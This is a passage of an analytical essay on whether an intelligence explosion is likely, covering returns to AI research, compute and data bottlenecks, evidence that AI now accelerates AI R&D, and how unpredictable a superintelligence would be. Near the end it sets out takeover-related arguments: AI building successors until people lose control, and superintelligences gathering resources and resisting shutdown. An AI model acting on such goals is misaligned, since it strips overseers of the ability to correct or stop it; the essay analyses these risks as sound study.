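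Tadepalli's estimate of *r* rests on uncertain inputs. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth, and the highest is about thirteen times the lowest. Used alone, the highest would put *r* at 1.36 and the lowest at 0.1. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that depended on scale, and only a factor of 2.6 from changes that did not. If that is right, much of what researchers have counted as software progress required increasingly large computers, and a self-improvement loop running on a fixed stock of computers would not get those gains.

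### Would the loop run out of compute?

The most serious technical objection to an explosion through software alone is that researchers find out what works in AI by running experiments, which require compute. Companies' computing power grew enormously during the years behind the estimates above, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the additional compute. If compute stayed fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

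Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plentiful research labour can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that a value that low would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

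Tom Davidson quotes this argument and replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If labour and compute have equal weight, the maximum speed is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), compared with today's pace:

| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
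| 1 | no maximum |

A small error in σ makes a huge difference, and Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to its value. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and finds it implausible that the maximum speed is below 10 times today's.

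His best reply is that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. If each doubling of *A* doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, *R* still rises in step with *A* and there is no longer a maximum speed. A sceptic can answer that researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest current models, and that the computing power these tests need doesn't fall relative to what the models need.

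Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was about zero, which means that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

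Both results come from the same trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, and companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that neither is much use alone. When σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

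Neither number is reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate based on this assumption "could be badly wrong".

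Davidson has a separate objection to the near-frontier view. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he says it didn't. The objection is good but not decisive, because companies were hiring quickly throughout that decade, and Gundlach's result suggests that many of the new ideas helped because training runs were growing.

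The newest estimate of *r* does not help here, because Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A rough calculation shows how much this bottleneck could matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a similar growth equation to technology in general. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending, and assigns the rest to physical labour and equipment. Multiplying Epoch's original estimate of 1.4 for image recognition by 0.7 gives 0.98, just below the threshold of 1.

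Data could be a bottleneck too. Today's developers improve their data by paying human experts and copying software that humans built. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this supply runs out above the human level, and that AI would then have to produce better data for itself. It concludes that the shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, said in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data would definitely slow things down, because AI needs it to master research in the first place. Davidson replied in the same article that "The market economy will find a way." That may be true, but it leaves open how long the market would take.

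### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence for it. He recalls a famous 1960 model that extended the observed growth of world population until it reached infinity in 2026, though that growth did not last.

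His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

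This is correct, but the growth model already includes it as the exponent *b*. Thorstad needs the stronger claim that *b* is larger than *a*, and his semiconductor example suggests the opposite. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while annual research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. That gives returns of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for computer hardware, but warn that these may be too high because factories also improved through practice and scale. They add that much of the money went on experiments, which extra thinking might not have replaced.

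Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Tadepalli's model partly addresses this objection, because some research tasks always remain beyond AI in it, yet an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough. He estimates that each time AI doubles the length of the tasks it can complete, it takes over about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before.

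However, his calculation assumes that an AI able to do tasks of a given length can do every shorter task. A single short task that is hard to automate, such as judging which research directions are worth pursuing, would break that assumption. Thorstad has this kind of bottleneck in mind, so the calculation leaves his objection largely unanswered.

Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts count against an explosion through better hardware, but a software explosion is limited by how good software for existing chips can get. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be near their best after decades of work. Eth and Davidson reply that the first AI able to automate AI research will probably need orders of magnitude more computation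 to train than a human brain performs while growing up. If so, brains show that much more efficient learning is possible.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

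Whether improvement looks exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400-point lead multiplying the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noticed that changing the scale can make his argument succeed or fail. Thorstad invited defenders of the Singularity to name a measure that does grow exponentially, and a plausible candidate now comes from the evaluator METR, which estimates how long a skilled human would need for the tasks an AI system can complete half the time. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

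METR's measure is the kind of scale Thorstad invites, but it doesn't explain why a large rise on any such scale should bring a matching rise in the ability to design AI, or in power over the world, which he also wants to know. Tadepalli also attributes only 46 per cent of the growth in task length to better software, and the rest to growing compute.

### Hanson's growth without a special loop

Hanson has different doubts, according to Chalmers. He thinks the argument's conclusion is too weak to be interesting, because intelligence is already growing and, given enough time, would become superhuman without any self-improving machine. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy keep adding to what people can do together.

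Chalmers replies that Hanson overlooks how long such gains take. At three IQ points a decade, the gain after 300 years would be 90 points, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. Economic and cultural growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain as large as the gap between a mouse and a human. Hanson expects a similar gain within centuries, but Chalmers finds no argument for such a speed-up.

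That answers the claim that ordinary growth would get there just as soon, but it leaves open whether AI would improve mainly through its own work or with help from the rest of the economy. If progress at an AI company depends heavily on chipmakers, data suppliers and discoveries made elsewhere, improving its own software raises its total research effort only a little. In the growth model, this makes *a* small. Tadepalli describes a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which AI is one sector in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. Growth through such a loop would be less sudden because it depends on factories, which take time to build.

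### The size of the jump

Davidson and Houlden tried to convert all of this into years of progress, the unit that defines a discontinuity. They imagine a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. In their simulations, software progress initially becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Whether it then speeds up further depends on *r*, which falls towards zero as the software approaches its limit. They place that limit between a million-fold and a ten-quadrillion-fold improvement in efficiency, an estimate they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork.

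They conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. They don't expect thirty without a major change in how AI works. Three years is not a large jump by the standard of past technologies, and computer chess had a bigger one in 2007. But the chess jump affected only one game. This one would affect everything AI can do, and it would begin when AI systems already match human experts at AI research. At recent rates, three years of progress is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in the compute used to develop AI.

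In Forethought's note on compute, Davidson gave another estimate of the chance, 10 to 40 per cent. This was for a larger jump, equivalent to a hundred-thousandfold increase within a year, or about five years of progress, so the estimates are roughly compatible. But they come from the same person, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Much of the suddenness in these simulations comes from AI taking over the research, before the feedback loop has had any effect. A jump can therefore happen even when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case where *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the first year still brings about five years' worth of progress. If AI took on the work gradually, as it has begun to do, some of the speed-up would come earlier and the handover would be less abrupt. Davidson and Houlden also simulated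 a gradual handover and found that their broad conclusions still held.

They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. The model leaves out growth in compute, which would make the jump larger. It also assumes that the company never pauses to let people understand what the AI has discovered, check that it is safe or ask whether it is legal.

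## How much of AI research does AI already do?

At Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose most of the research questions. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In it, the company says that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

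AI could speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. It might make research three times faster and then add no further speedup. Or each better AI model might speed up research enough that the next improvement arrives sooner than the last, which the growth model requires for an explosion. Even a large speedup measured at a single moment is consistent with both possibilities.

### Code and experiments

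Before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its programming tool Claude Code, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, after four years of little change. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

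Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that the rise still implies that coding agents more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He sees two possible explanations. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, but required so much other work alongside it that researchers shifted their time to that work. Or coding may have sped up less, but extra code was valuable enough that researchers produced much more of it. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader replied that a team that can produce code more easily may test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

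In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the truth to be somewhat lower. That caution is reasonable, because in a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate the help they get from AI. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the small sample and the framing of the questions.

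Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not become 52 times faster.

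In another project, Claude agents designed the experiments themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The last limit matters most for a feedback loop, because a discovery that works only in small models does not make the next Claude a better researcher.

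Automatic scoring can also overstate what AI can do. Anthropic notes that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI went from almost no success to nearly full marks in two years. But according to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass a version of this test.

### Choosing what to try

Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running, and here the evidence is much weaker. Anthropic searched research sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better in 64 per cent of the 129 cases, up from 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025.

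Anthropic had picked these moments because the human had made a poor choice. In a separate set of 127 moments where the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates hold generally, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if at least about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence that the models improved, though the judge was a Claude model.

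*METR*, a profile of the evaluator, describes weak judgement in practical work too. On an unpublished machine-learning task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, while an earlier Claude model rediscovered two. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research a great deal even without good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument for fast progress but a weaker one for a feedback loop, because the work left to people could become the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Anthropic already has one such bottleneck, because its engineers struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

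The company describes three possible futures:

- **The trend stalls.** Good judgement may need a new idea rather than more training, or chips and electricity may run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has yet stopped improving.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the development while people set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks the evidence points this way.
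- **AI builds its own successors.** Available compute and the discovery of more efficient methods then determine the pace, and people mostly check the results. Rare flaws in today's models could multiply from one generation to the next until people lose control.

Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a pause before the last of these arrives.

### Twice the old pace

These figures cover only parts of the research process. The best evidence on the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence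 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

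*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company said it was plausible that the speed-up had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

If progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, that would be weak evidence for a loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit that pattern, with a single jump at Mythos Preview. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue the steeper climb. But AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier acceleration, visible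 on three of four measures, to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025 too.

If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must be helping individual researchers by much more than that. Progress comes partly from larger training runs. If these supplied half of the old pace and grow no faster now, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software must improve two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as progress quickens, she settles on about ten times. Anthropic staff informally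 report a figure of about twelve times, but the earlier doubts about self-reports apply here too.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She points out that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assessment can't establish whether the speed-up will compound.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must raise total research effort despite limited compute, and the extra effort must produce better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has raised his estimates of the other two only a little. The acceleration counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress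 to several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that "It could still go either way."

### The fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

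In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

However, the old rate may be a poor baseline. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. The figures fit this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more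 than three years of progress at the slow rate. People achieved that without AI doing the research, so a steep fall doesn't require a feedback loop.

The measure also has problems. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed the way its models split text into units, which can affect the scores. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Loss also doesn't measure anything models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

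On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki's proposal that developers use loss to help pace their work. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three unreleased models on the curve, the latest of which, from November, has a much lower loss. OpenAI's past troubles can't explain a sharp fall at Anthropic, although one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

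The same report quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of this year's Claude models each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If developers can improve on the best models without enormous training runs, better methods must account for much of the progress. A software explosion would need such methods, but the training figures don't show how much AI helped to find them.

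### Looking for a loop

The clearest sign of a self-feeding loop would be that each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, even though compute grows no faster than before. A one-off boost would shorten the doubling time once, after which it would hold steady or lengthen as ideas became harder to find. METR's fit to the loss data can't distinguish between the two because it allows for only one change of pace. A longer record would help, but by the time the pattern was clear, an explosion might be well under way.

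A company could learn more quickly by giving similar research teams the same compute but different generations of AI model, and measuring how fast each team improves a training process. The feedback loop would sustain itself if each new generation raised the pace by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research. The teams would have to check their improvements at close to full scale, because the agents' work on weak supervision did not carry over.

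Anthropic already has some of the relevant records. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks, but the public version omits both. The company said its redactions covered information that could speed up other developers.

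## Is what follows essentially unpredictable?

Vinge's most quoted claim about the Singularity is that nobody can see past it. In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to notice this, because they extrapolated for a living. They "felt an opaque wall across the future", and it was getting closer. Vinge also recalled that when he made an early attempt at a story about a mind smarter than his own, the editor John Campbell answered, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about such minds, reproduces this recollection.

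The wall could hide four different things:

- when the process will start
- what will set it off
- what a superintelligence will do, step by step
- how things will end for people

Someone can be unable to predict some aspects of the future but still able to predict others. For example, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but knows who will win.

Vinge was also less sure than his readers tend to be that what follows the Singularity is unknowable. Hanson complained in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for people who should have been thinking about the future. In reply, Vinge defended only a "mild form" of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than in the past. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" for the strong form, though he still found it intuitive. He held to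 that intuition in a 2008 interview, reproduced in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. Few people would dispute the mild form, so the strong form is the one that needs testing.

### When it starts

Vinge thought the start could be predicted and gave dates for it, as people still do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). By AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). In November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal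 AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) gave much later dates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
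| Hassabis | Human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the gap comes from differences between the milestones. An AI might match an ordinary person at most kinds of thinking long before it could beat excellent lawyers, accountants and translators at nearly all their work. The panel also had to estimate when most panellists would *agree* that such a system exists, which could take a while longer.

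The figures in the last column assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039, so the overall chance of arrival by then, within thirteen years, is roughly 20 per cent. The same calculation gives 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the typical expert's even-odds date is later than the headline figure of 2050.

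None of these milestones marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop could begin once AI does AI research well, even if it is still mediocre at other occupations, such as accounting.

The panel's short-range forecasts have done badly. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

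The writer Benjamin Todd scored a year and a half of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters were among the least accurate. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

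These misses are a reason to doubt the panel's late dates, but a weaker one than they first appear. Todd scored forecasts from a single period when AI advanced quickly, and most of the measures were benchmarks or revenue. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The panel's milestone covers every desk job in the economy, so progress toward it may look more like changes in employment than gains on a benchmark. Over longer periods, forecasters have instead predicted advances too early, as Good and Yudkowsky did.

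Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who brought their AGI dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. They may have been right to respond to the news each time, but a forecast that moves later and then earlier again within two years can't have a strong basis. Even so, a range from 2028 to the 2060s reflects wide but ordinary uncertainty, and it doesn't show that what follows is essentially unpredictable.

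### What sets it off

Vinge expected the "precipitating event" to surprise even the people who caused it. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

The philosopher Karl Popper had a general argument for this kind of surprise, which he summarised in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
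2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Anyone who can predict a discovery in full detail has already made it. For example, someone who could have written down in 1900 what Einstein would publish about relativity in 1905 would have discovered relativity in 1900. Popper thought this settled the matter "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface.

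But the second step holds only for the *content* of a discovery. Chipmakers planned for decades around steady doublings without knowing which inventions would deliver them. The AI researchers who guessed 2054 were badly wrong, but they didn't need to know the proof to guess. Popper accepted in the same preface that people can predict what will happen under stated conditions, as economists do. He was arguing against the theory that history must pass through certain stages. Mises Wire records the objection that even Marx, Popper's most famous target, described tendencies, not certainties. If that exempts Marx from Popper's criticism, it exempts most AI forecasters too.

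Vinge himself made a good prediction about what would come before the Singularity. In 1998 he said he would bet against a Singularity if people kept building very large computer systems through software engineering, with every step determined in advance. He thought it was probably on its way if they turned to methods closer to biology, and that the most powerful systems might then best be described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of writing line by line, came to dominate AI research at about that time. Another symptom he named, lasting unemployment caused by technology, hasn't appeared yet.

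Today's forecasters are more specific about the trigger. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is worth watching for, but reaching it need not start an explosion. In the growth model, that depends on whether returns to research are above 1, and there is no visible sign when they cross that threshold. People can say that an explosion would probably begin inside a frontier developer's research programme, and roughly what conditions it needs. Vinge may still be right that those present won't recognise the moment.

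### What a superintelligence will do, step by step

The strongest argument for unpredictability uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict its next move, you could play as well as it does by making that move yourself. So when its programmers built a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to always predict its moves.

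They could still foresee the result. Suppose a novice playing a much stronger opponent can only guess among 20 legal moves on each of the opponent's 40 turns. The chance of guessing every move correctly is about one in 10⁵², but the novice can be almost certain of losing. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, in which one becomes less sure of the other player's moves and surer of the outcome as that player gets smarter.

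A thought experiment on the same page shows how this differs from ordinary randomness. Suppose you wrote down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picked its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, you would have exactly the same expectations about which move each program will make. But if RandomBlue made a move you thought unlikely, you would expect to beat it sooner because it had probably blundered, while the same move from Deep Blue would worry you because it had probably seen something you missed.

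*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof works only against the claim that people could predict *every* decision. Yampolskiy states his conclusion that way and grants that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict an answer must be clever enough to find it. But developers can learn a program's answer in advance, without being any smarter, by running a copy of it, provided that the copy behaves the same way under test and that running it is safe. Neither condition can be taken for granted with a superintelligence, but these are practical problems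 that a definition of intelligence can't settle.

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. Rice proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose, for example, that a checker could determine whether any given program will ever print the word "fire". We could take any program, stop it from printing anything, and add a last line that prints "fire". The new program would print the word only if the old one finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

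Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't imply that any particular program is beyond analysis. Anyone can see what a program does if it only prints "hello" and stops. Engineers can also write software so that they can prove things about it. The theorem applies to word processors as much as to superintelligence, so it can't explain why superintelligence in particular should be unpredictable. The real difficulty is that training fills a modern AI model with billions of numbers that nobody chose, and researchers can prove very little about the result. Better methods might overcome that difficulty, but not the limit set by Rice's theorem.

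Being unable to predict the details need not prevent broader predictions either. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated worlds in which the only way to learn the exact future is to run the simulation. They found that some of these worlds become predictable if one ignores the fine detail, just as engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

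Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that an AI that designs its own successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Each generation of machines in an intelligence explosion would therefore face the same limit on prediction that people face. A machine that cared about its goals might hesitate to build something smarter that could abandon them. Chalmers counts disinclination among the possible defeaters, and the machines could be disinclined as well as their makers.

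### How things end for people

The outcome is harder to predict than chess makes it look, because chess has fixed rules and everyone knows that Deep Blue is trying to win. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world isn't limited to a fixed set of moves, and people don't fully know the world's rules. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, and repeats its question of why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

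Some limits still look solid. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. A superintelligence won't send messages faster than light unless relativity is wrong, and it can't get more operations out of a kilogram of matter than Lloyd's limit allows. AI Impacts explains that in a chaotic system, a small initial uncertainty makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence. A superintelligence might know a great deal about the climate and still be unable to say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next year. These exclusions are useful, but they leave open a very wide range of outcomes, including human extinction.

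Predictions about a superintelligence's intermediate goals are more useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, a point Bostrom later developed. Almost any long-term project goes better with more resources, and it goes badly if someone switches off the machine pursuing it. We can therefore expect many kinds of superintelligence to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if we don't know their final goals. Yampolskiy calls these intermediate goals universal, which is too strong, because an AI that aimed only to finish a short task and stop would have little reason to gather more resources. But the prediction is hard to fault as a tendency among machines with large, lasting goals.

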